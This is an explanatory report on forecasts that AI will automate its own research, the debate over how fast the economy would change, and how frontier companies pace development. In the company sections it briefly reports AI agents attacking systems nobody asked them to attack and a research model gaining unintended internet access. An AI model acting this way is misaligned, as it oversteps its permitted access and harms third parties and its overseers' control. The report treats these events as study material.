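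Other forecasts fall in the same few years. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60 per cent chance that AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. His position gives him inside knowledge and also a commercial interest. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

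### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have trusted benchmarks too much. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, so it leaves out work with unclear goals, half-documented systems and colleagues who change their minds. According to the charts that forecasters extend, by 2027 AI should be completing tasks that would take people years. Naam finds that the gap between those charts and real work inside OpenAI and Google is widening. If he is right, the forecasts are wrong about the rate of progress as well as its current level.

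The distinction matters because a fixed gap would only delay AI's progress on real work. If AI manages tasks a third as long in real work as on benchmarks, and task length doubles every four months, real work lags by a little over six months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) gives some support for a fixed gap. It estimates that the gap between companies' internal tasks and METR's tests is a factor of two or three, and reports no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. But that estimate came before the slowdown that Naam found at OpenAI between June and October, so it doesn't address his evidence.

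The same Redwood essay gives him some support. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time seems to be about 20 times that on METR's tests, where the author had expected a factor of about four. AI ability therefore varies enormously with how easily the result can be checked, and Anthropic's index relies on checkable tasks. A company could double its score on such tasks while AI improved much less on its hardest research problems.

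Naam's evidence and METR's also come from different companies. METR studied only Anthropic. Naam uses almost no data from Anthropic, because it has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI has. Both could be right if Anthropic has pulled ahead or found better ways to work with AI.

Naam's finding is a stronger objection to the dates than to the speed-up METR measured. Assistants that handle hour-long tasks can make researchers much faster if people plan the work and combine the pieces. A superhuman AI researcher would also have to do the planning, over months. AI can so far complete only short real-world tasks, which suggests that this is further off than the index implies.

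Another doubt is whether AI's contributions to research caused the acceleration. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of training can speed up progress in AI ability even if AI did none of the research behind it. METR argues that the effects of such causes fade, while the acceleration has continued. But one year is a short time to tell a lasting change from a long burst, especially when Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence.

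The choice of index also matters, since Anthropic's version shows a faster recent rise than Epoch AI's own. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds no clear explanation for the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives the top of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's because coding matters more for the software loop. That is reasonable, but coding is also the work Anthropic has most reason to train its models for, so part of the rise may reflect where the company put its effort.

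Faster progress can also cost more. If a company doubles its pace of progress while tripling its research budget, including the chips that run its AI agents, each unit of progress costs 50 per cent more. The company is moving faster by spending more, and the speed lasts only while the budget grows. In the first half of 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to AI coding rose a hundredfold. That can't happen many more times, because no share can exceed 100 per cent, and some of this year's gains may come from that one-time shift.

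Acceleration can continue despite rising costs as long as customers keep paying. But it then depends on revenue and new hardware, so it is part of the slower feedback through the whole economy. The software loop alone should still be judged against the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, and their central figures put it somewhat below that threshold. Anthropic's newer staff polls would put it above, but those polls aren't reliable.

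### What 2027 should reveal

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a July 2025 workshop at which observers were already divided. Some saw AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation and perhaps a rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The dates in the November forecasts are now close enough that the coming year should provide evidence for one view or the other.

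Anthropic's index is the obvious measure to watch, but not every result would be decisive. If the software loop is strong, each model should speed up work on the next, and the pace should rise well above twice the old rate during 2027. If reasoning models or a one-time shift of chips caused most of the acceleration, the pace should fall back toward the old rate. A pace that stays at twice the old rate would be harder to interpret, because the research-taste method predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even with no further acceleration.

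The work that people still do would provide better evidence. In August 2026, AI did about a quarter of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. If that share passes half by the middle of 2027 and the remaining tasks include choosing experiments, the forecasters will look right. If it stalls while staff spend their days deciding what to try, Naam's account will look better. The length of real tasks at OpenAI would be an equally good sign, since his argument depends on that length continuing to grow slowly. Anthropic could help by releasing comparable figures. McCandlish promised in November that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

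Companies could also test the labour uplift by withholding their newest model from randomly chosen teams for a month and comparing their output with that of other teams. This would slow their progress somewhat, but it would replace the Slack polls with a measurement. They could publish the ratio of research spending to index points to show whether the speed comes from better methods or larger budgets, without revealing any technique.

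Deliberate delays will make these forecasts harder to test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. If companies postpone training runs, the dates will slip even if the loop is as strong as the forecasters believe. Outsiders would then need to know how much compute and staff time went into each new model to tell whether a missed date reflected a weak loop or a company's caution.

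## From capable AI to a changed economy

If a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the rest of the economy will look much the same a month later. Before output can rise, developers have to invent a system that can do a job, firms and households have to adopt it, and the work people still do has to keep up with the automated work. An intelligence explosion would speed up invention. People who expect the economy to change within years and people who expect it to take decades disagree mainly about whether the other two steps would also speed up.

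### Ability, use and gain

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) separate these steps with three numbers: the share of all work that AI can affect, the share of that work for which people use it, and the productivity gain each time they do. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of all work that people do with AI.

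| | Mid-2026 | Modest change, 2030 | Substantial change, 2030 | Extreme change, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people use it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% to 57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

If AI could affect half of all work by 2030, as in the extreme scenario, but people still used it for only a tenth of that work, they would do 5 per cent of all work with AI, hardly more than in the modest scenario. If adoption instead rose to the extreme scenario's level while AI's ability stayed where it is, the figure would be 8 per cent. A very large effect on output requires ability and adoption to rise together, and AI companies directly control only ability.

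Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They leave out robots, which is largely why they stop at 2030, and some of the feedback between research and automation.

### The electric factory

The electric motor is the usual precedent for a long delay between a technology and its effects. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of factory power to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879 and opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories. They reached half only around 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that rise to electric motors.

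In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. Builders stacked the floors to keep the shafts short, and managers placed machines according to the power they needed. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came later, when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then spread the factory over a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and engineers who knew how to design them, and an owner whose steam plant still worked well had little reason to scrap it.

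AI needs much less new equipment, because people reach it through computers and phones they already own. Newer technologies have also tended to spread faster. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of American households and the telephone took about six, while later inventions took less time.

But offices have an equivalent of the shafts and belts in the way their work is organized. An insurer that gives its claims staff an AI to write letters faster is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. The larger gain would come from rebuilding the whole claims process around AI, which would change who is responsible for a decision, what records the company keeps and what its regulator has to approve. Electrification suggests that this kind of change is slow when people have to work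 it out by trial and error, but it doesn't show how long the change would take if AI could work out much of it.

### The case for decades

The best-known case for a slow transformation is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly. In slides on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

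They divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on speed, and faster research raises only the first limit. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to act together. For example, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious.

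Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to recursive self-improvement. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also wrote in September 2025 that AI research was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. That judgement looks much weaker after METR's findings at Anthropic, but the economic argument doesn't depend on it, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities improve quickly.

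The harder problem for their view is that AI might do some of the work that makes up the outside obstacles. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their business. An AI that could do this work would greatly shorten this stage. It could also help new firms, which have no old procedures to dismantle, compete with established ones. It would do less to shorten a clinical trial or a legislative vote, and groups that stand to lose from a change could delay it further.

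Their thesis is also hard to test. They told critics that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025, but declined to describe 2035 or 2045, saying that people's choices will decide which future happens. That is a reasonable position for someone advising governments, but it offers little help in judging whether the transformation will take ten years or forty.

### Weak links

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reaches a similarly long timescale with a more exact argument. Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies most estimates of the software loop, points out that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.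 Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links, because the slowest necessary task limits the output of the whole process.

A small example gives the size of the effect. Divide the economy into two equally important halves, A and B, and set σ, the measure of how easily one input replaces another, at 0.5, as Korinek and colleagues do. Output is then

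1 / (½ ÷ A + ½ ÷ B)

where A and B are the amounts of work done in each half, both equal to 1 today. Now suppose AI does all of A in unlimited quantities for nothing. The term ½ ÷ A falls to zero, and output rises from 1 to 2. The formula is the same as the one for average speed over a journey. A driver who covers the first half of the distance instantly still has to drive the second half, so the average speed only doubles.

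That result assumes that the people who used to do A now do nothing. If they all move to B, twice as many people work on it, so B rises to 2 and output rises to 4.

For any share s of tasks that becomes free, output rises to (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if workers stay put, and to the power 1/(1 − σ) if they all move. The second expression is the ceiling that Tadepalli applied to AI research. With half of all tasks free, the results depend heavily on σ:

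| σ | Workers stay put | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times today's output | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |

Workers would be slow to change occupations. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, almost one in five people in cognitive occupations is unemployed in 2030, partly because a software engineer can't easily become an electrician. An economy that had just automated half its tasks could therefore spend years at between two and four times its previous size.

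These are still one-off gains, and their effect on growth depends on how long they take to arrive. A doubling spread over 30 years adds about 2.3 per cent a year to growth, while a quadrupling over ten years adds almost 15 per cent. Weak links limit how much the economy gains from automating a given set of tasks, and how quickly those gains arrive depends largely on adoption and retraining.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the formula to the American economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if σ were 0.5. Cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP, and automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by a little under a fifth if σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, or by 50 per cent if σ were 0.5. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two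 at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, adds that such changes would take a few decades.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas, which in turn produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5 per cent of tasks always needed people, perhaps including caring for dementia patients, growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year.

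Their measurements of past automation are uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines had taken over in each year. From its answers, they calculate that since 1950 machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

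Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects to the simulation's structure. In the simulation, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where profits would be largest. The simulation also has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow when human labour ran short. Adding any of these features would probably speed up growth, although Coey has not built a model that includes them.

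Jones accepts that growth could explode, but thinks it would do so slowly. In slides for a talk on the essay, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links may speed up AI's harms even as they slow its benefits, because damage to one link, such as the financial system, can seriously hurt everything that depends on it.

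### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI would probably produce a century's worth of new technology in less than ten years by greatly increasing the world's research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The amount of AI work that companies can run grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold and the number of chips available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. AI effort is still small compared with human effort, but once the two are equal, the total would grow at nearly the AI rate.

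The growth rate of research effort strongly affects how long a century's worth of research would take. Human research effort growing at 4 per cent a year would total about 1,250 times its first-year level over a century. If AI effort started level with human effort and grew 25-fold a year, it would match that total in less than three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on power and chips to slow the growth of effective training compute to about fivefold a year. If AI effort grew at that rate, matching the total would still take less than five years.

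This arithmetic already allows for ideas getting harder to find, since it compares the same total effort. But it assumes that research needs only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up much less. Some fields could therefore make a century's worth of progress while others make perhaps 20 years' worth.

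"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the pace of change by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years, while people still think and hold meetings at their ordinary speed. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. Astronauts land on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

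MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions would not speed up with the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to delay AI's effects, because AI has effects only when somebody deploys it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think slow institutions are dangerous, because some discoveries, such as new weapons, could force governments to make decisions before the wider economy had changed much. Their argument is stronger for weapons and software, which a small group can put to use, than for housing or medical care.

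### Robots that build robots

The argument that the whole economy could change within years also depends on machines that can build, because most output involves physical things. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two feedback loops to the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories, and the extra chips go into better AI and robots.

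| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone speeds up progress | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^13 |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new designs into factories and print enough chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5, or 10^14 with solar power collected in space |

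Assuming full automation and setting aside regulation and war, they put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent when the software and chip technology loops work together, and at 90 per cent when all three loops do. They expect chip production to be the last to be fully automated, because robotics has advanced more slowly than other kinds of AI.

The slowest loop is the most likely to produce accelerating growth, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. In the terms used for software, this means returns of exactly 1, which gives steady exponential growth. If the robots also improve robot design even slightly, growth accelerates. Scarce minerals could push returns below 1, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

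How soon output would double is much less certain. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The blogger attributes nearly all of the difference to assumptions about when robots will match human workers. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov supposes that a fully automated robot industry could double in about a year.

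| Forecast or scenario | What grows | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent history | World output | About 25 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern, 2075 | US income per person | 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines like computers, 2040 | US income per person | About 7 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change, 2030 | US GDP | 5 years |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | Economic output | Less than 3 years |
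| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Robot industry | 1 year |

Ordinary economic statistics provide a rough check on the shortest of these times. Korinek and colleagues take machines, buildings and other capital to be worth 3.5 years of output, with 5 per cent wearing out each year. If robots were free and did everything people do now, and all the economy's output went into more capital, the capital stock would grow by about 24 per cent a year and double in a little over three years. Jones and Tonetti start from capital worth 2.5 years of output, which gives a doubling time of a little over two years.

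For output to double in one year, each unit of capital would have to produce roughly three times as much as it does now. Factories could get part of the way by running day and night, and a robot industry doesn't need houses, which make up a large part of today's capital. But robots would cost money, and people would still consume much of what the economy makes. A robot industry could grow faster than the whole economy for a while by buying parts from other industries, though eventually its suppliers would have to grow at the same pace. A one-year doubling is possible on these figures, but ambitious for the first generation of robots.

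### A twenty-year path

Nesov's essay describes a slow start followed by a fast industrial expansion. AI systems may reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but with present methods they learn a deep new skill only when a company trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. So an AI that can build its successor without help might still improve slowly. He also expects the supply of computing power to grow more slowly after 2028, and much more slowly after 2032, as chipmakers run short of skilled workers and of the machines that print the finest circuits.

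| Years | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2028–2032 | AI can do all the work of building the next model |
| 2030–2034 | Robots become useful for most kinds of work |
| 2034–2039 | After three to five years of converting factories, the robot industry can support as much chip-making as human industry |
| 2044–2050 | Ten yearly doublings have multiplied its capacity about 1,000-fold |

With 1,000 times the compute, companies could train new models 1,000 times as fast, and centuries of research would take months. On this path, the industrial boom comes before superintelligence and causes it. If the software loop runs first, the order is reversed.

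Nesov offers the path as an upper bound, in case nobody finds a much better way for AI to learn. A reply beneath the essay gives a 50 per cent chance of takeoff by 2032. The path's dates also assume that each stage starts only after the one before it. Several readers objected that investors would pay for robot factories long before robots became profitable, as they did for data centres. That could shorten the middle of the path by a few years. Converting human industry would still take time, because a new robot industry the size of carmaking, with annual revenue of two to three trillion dollars, needs suppliers for every part.

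### Who uses AI now

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on what surveys count. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of a US Census Bureau survey, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one part of the business between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 per cent used AI. Fortune reported that the Census figure for all firms had reached about a quarter by December 2026. Firms had expected it to be 22 per cent in the middle of that year.

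Workers and consumers report more use than firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. Self-reported use of generative AI, at work or at home, reached 62 per cent in May, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Electricity took decades to reach that share of households, although it required building power lines.

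These figures show how many people have tried AI but little about how heavily they rely on it. A firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI agents. In the Census analysis, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer functions. This is why Korinek and colleagues assume that people use AI for only a tenth of the work it could affect, well below the share of firms that have adopted it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent.

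The pattern resembles American factories around 1900, when many had electric light and few had rearranged their machines. But we can't tell from the surveys why use is low today. Firms may be slow to reorganise around tools that already work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Or the tools may not yet be reliable enough to take over whole jobs, in which case adoption could jump when they are.

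Frontier companies offer some evidence for the second explanation. AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic in little over a year. Anthropic is unusual in having expert staff, work that a computer can check, and no need to wait for an outside vendor. Its experience suggests that diffusion will barely delay the software loop, but is much weaker evidence about hospitals or building firms.

### The premise that divides the camps

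*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy once it existed, rather than about how fast AI will progress.

Someone who fully accepts the weak-links argument could still expect rapid change, depending on how widely they expect AI to be used and how much they expect it to raise productivity. Jones co-wrote both the simulation in which growth reaches 2.5 per cent by 2075 and the scenario in which it reaches 15 per cent by 2030, and both assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Growth reaches 15 per cent in the second because it also assumes that AI can affect half of all work within four years, that people use it for most of that work, and that each use more than doubles productivity.

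Forecasts differ mainly on how long the economy would depend on things that extra intelligence can't quickly supply. Some of these are physical tasks, such as wiring a house, and Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones almost entirely about when robots will do them. Others are permission and trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor think will stay slow to obtain however capable AI becomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge these limits but expect abundant AI research to get around many of them within years.

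The evidence so far favours a slower transformation of physical work. Readers of Nesov's essay cited figures showing that about 85 per cent of humanoid robots are sold in China, where three-quarters of demand comes from education and research, including centres that sell training data back to the manufacturers. Robots that pay for themselves in ordinary kitchens or building sites would be a better sign of a fast transformation than more firms using chatbots.

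Office work could change much sooner, because an AI that can do a remote worker's whole job needs no robot body and much less reorganisation than electric motors did. The more useful measure there is the share of a firm's work that AI does without supervision. If that share stays small for years after AI can do the jobs reliably, it will support the view that economic change takes decades in a way that electrification alone can't.

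## Companies

The wider economy may take years to absorb a capable AI system, but the company that built it can use it for research as soon as training ends. The software loop would therefore start inside the few firms that already have the chips, the newest models and the researchers. Its speed would depend partly on those firms' choices, made under pressure from rivals, investors and their own spending promises.

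### What frontier companies have

By May 2026, only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars needed to develop a cutting-edge model, and three of them were getting little for their money, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Using the models for research is expensive too. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day at work. At $20,000 a day, that would be about $5 million per employee over 250 working days. A university group might be able to buy access to the same model, but not on that scale.

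Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee a fast feedback loop. OpenAI found that its own models' rate of improvement had risen only slightly, while Anthropic's has doubled on a similar measure.

Researchers are the other scarce input. Tom Davidson guesses in Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than 100 people drive the biggest innovations in AI. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million that year to lure researchers from its rivals. An AI as good as the top researchers would end the shortage.

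A company can't keep all of its advances to itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from others' work. They train their models on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and pick up ideas from blog posts and conversations. A company gives away less if it keeps its best model for its own staff, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

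### Internal deployment

Internal deployment means using a model for a company's own work, whether or not customers can use it too. Staff might have the model write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successor. In 2025, most of the researchers Transformer interviewed believed companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of their public ones. They thought hiding a better model for long would be costly because investors value a company by its technical lead.

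Companies now have stronger reasons to hold models back. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer. In November it was also holding back some newer models until its filters against misuse improved. Such gaps matter because, in METR's assessment of Anthropic, the recent acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. If models improve at twice their old pace, a public four months behind has missed what used to be eight months of progress.

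Delaying a release gives a company time to test a model and leaves rivals with less to copy, but unlike delaying research, it lets the software loop keep running on the unreleased model. For this reason, ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing. Such delays can even make an intelligence explosion harder to see from outside, because the public model falls further behind the one used for research.

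### What speeds companies up

Anthropic's finances show how much growth its plans require. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) takes these figures from a securities filing of 2 November:

| Item | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier |
| Growth over the previous quarter | About 47%, down from about 144% |
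| Operating result | Loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter |
| Net loss | $23.3 billion |
| Future spending commitments | About $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure |

The net loss is a poor guide to the business, because most of it is an accounting charge on loans that lenders can convert into shares. The commitments, which equal about 13 years of revenue at the current rate of $17 billion a quarter, matter more. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to almost $90 billion a year, more than the current annual revenue of $68 billion.

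Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly in a market where a better model can draw customers away within months. Long contracts also weaken the financial case for slowing down, because a company that has promised to pay for chips saves little money by leaving them idle.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. In its October prospectus for potential shareholders, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The media scholar David Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei's worries led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay the sale of shares. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it announced its training delay, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Shareholders may tolerate short delays, especially ones that don't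 hold up products.

Amodei stresses competitive pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he proposes a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and its rivals copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

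Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if even Anthropic's standards are far too low, rivals copying them while racing harder to build superintelligence would be a bad trade.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses hypothetical numbers to argue against one company stopping alone. If there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, then Anthropic worsens the odds by stopping while the rival continues. The arithmetic is sound, but every company can make the same argument and consider itself the careful one. If they all do, they all race, and each can sincerely believe that it is reducing the risk.

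### What slows companies down

Chips are the most immediate limit. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and chips that serve customers aren't available for experiments.

Security also takes time. A model that can do research is worth stealing, because a thief gets the result of a huge training run without paying for it. Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also replacing outside software with its own where it can. Security is one of the few sources of delay that companies have more reason to accept as models improve, because a better model is worth more to a thief.

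Liability gives companies a financial reason to be careful. Amodei argues that they should pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed every AI regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't properly align companies' incentives. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit might deter it from releasing a faulty product, but would do much less to deter it from risking a catastrophe whose damages far exceeded its worth.

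Employees can slow a company by resigning, objecting or telling outsiders what it is doing. This matters while researchers are scarce and rivals want to hire them. But once AI did most of the research, a company would lose much less when people left.

Accidents can also change a company's course. Amodei gave two reasons for his September call to slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable swarm could do far more within 6 to 12 months.

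### Two voluntary delays

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining (the long main training run) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

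As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher.

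A company that slows down by choice should be able to show that the delay happened and that the company lost something by waiting. Anthropic's delay probably did happen, though outsiders can't check its exact length because nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule. One LessWrong reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and misleading investors in a prospectus carries legal risk.

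### Why six weeks might buy three days

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group also modelled the effect of requiring a waiting period, throughout the takeoff, before any new model can be used for research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to extend this analysis to superintelligence (ASI).

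| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, every model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, every model | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
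| 60-day wait, every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The effects are small because research continues. During a wait, staff use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. During the training delay, they can also keep finding better algorithms to use when the run starts.

By a simplified calculation, a six-week delay to a company's next model can set its research back by only about three days. If the model would make research 7 per cent faster than the current one does, the company would lose 7 per cent of 42 days' work. If the model would make research 50 per cent faster, it would lose 21 days' work at the current pace, which would take two weeks to make up with the new model.

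The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The mathematician Olle Häggström gets a higher figure of 84 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) by assuming that AI is six generations from escaping human control, with a 14-day wait for each, and that no progress happens during the waits. He considers those assumptions generous to Anthropic, and still thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

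Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The error could be larger if researchers need a new large model to make progress. Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies are consistent with extra researchers adding almost nothing without more large experiments. If so, much of the research would have to wait for the new model, and the delay could set progress back by most of the six weeks. The estimate also covers only the postponed training run, and moving more than 100 people to other work could slow Anthropic for much longer.

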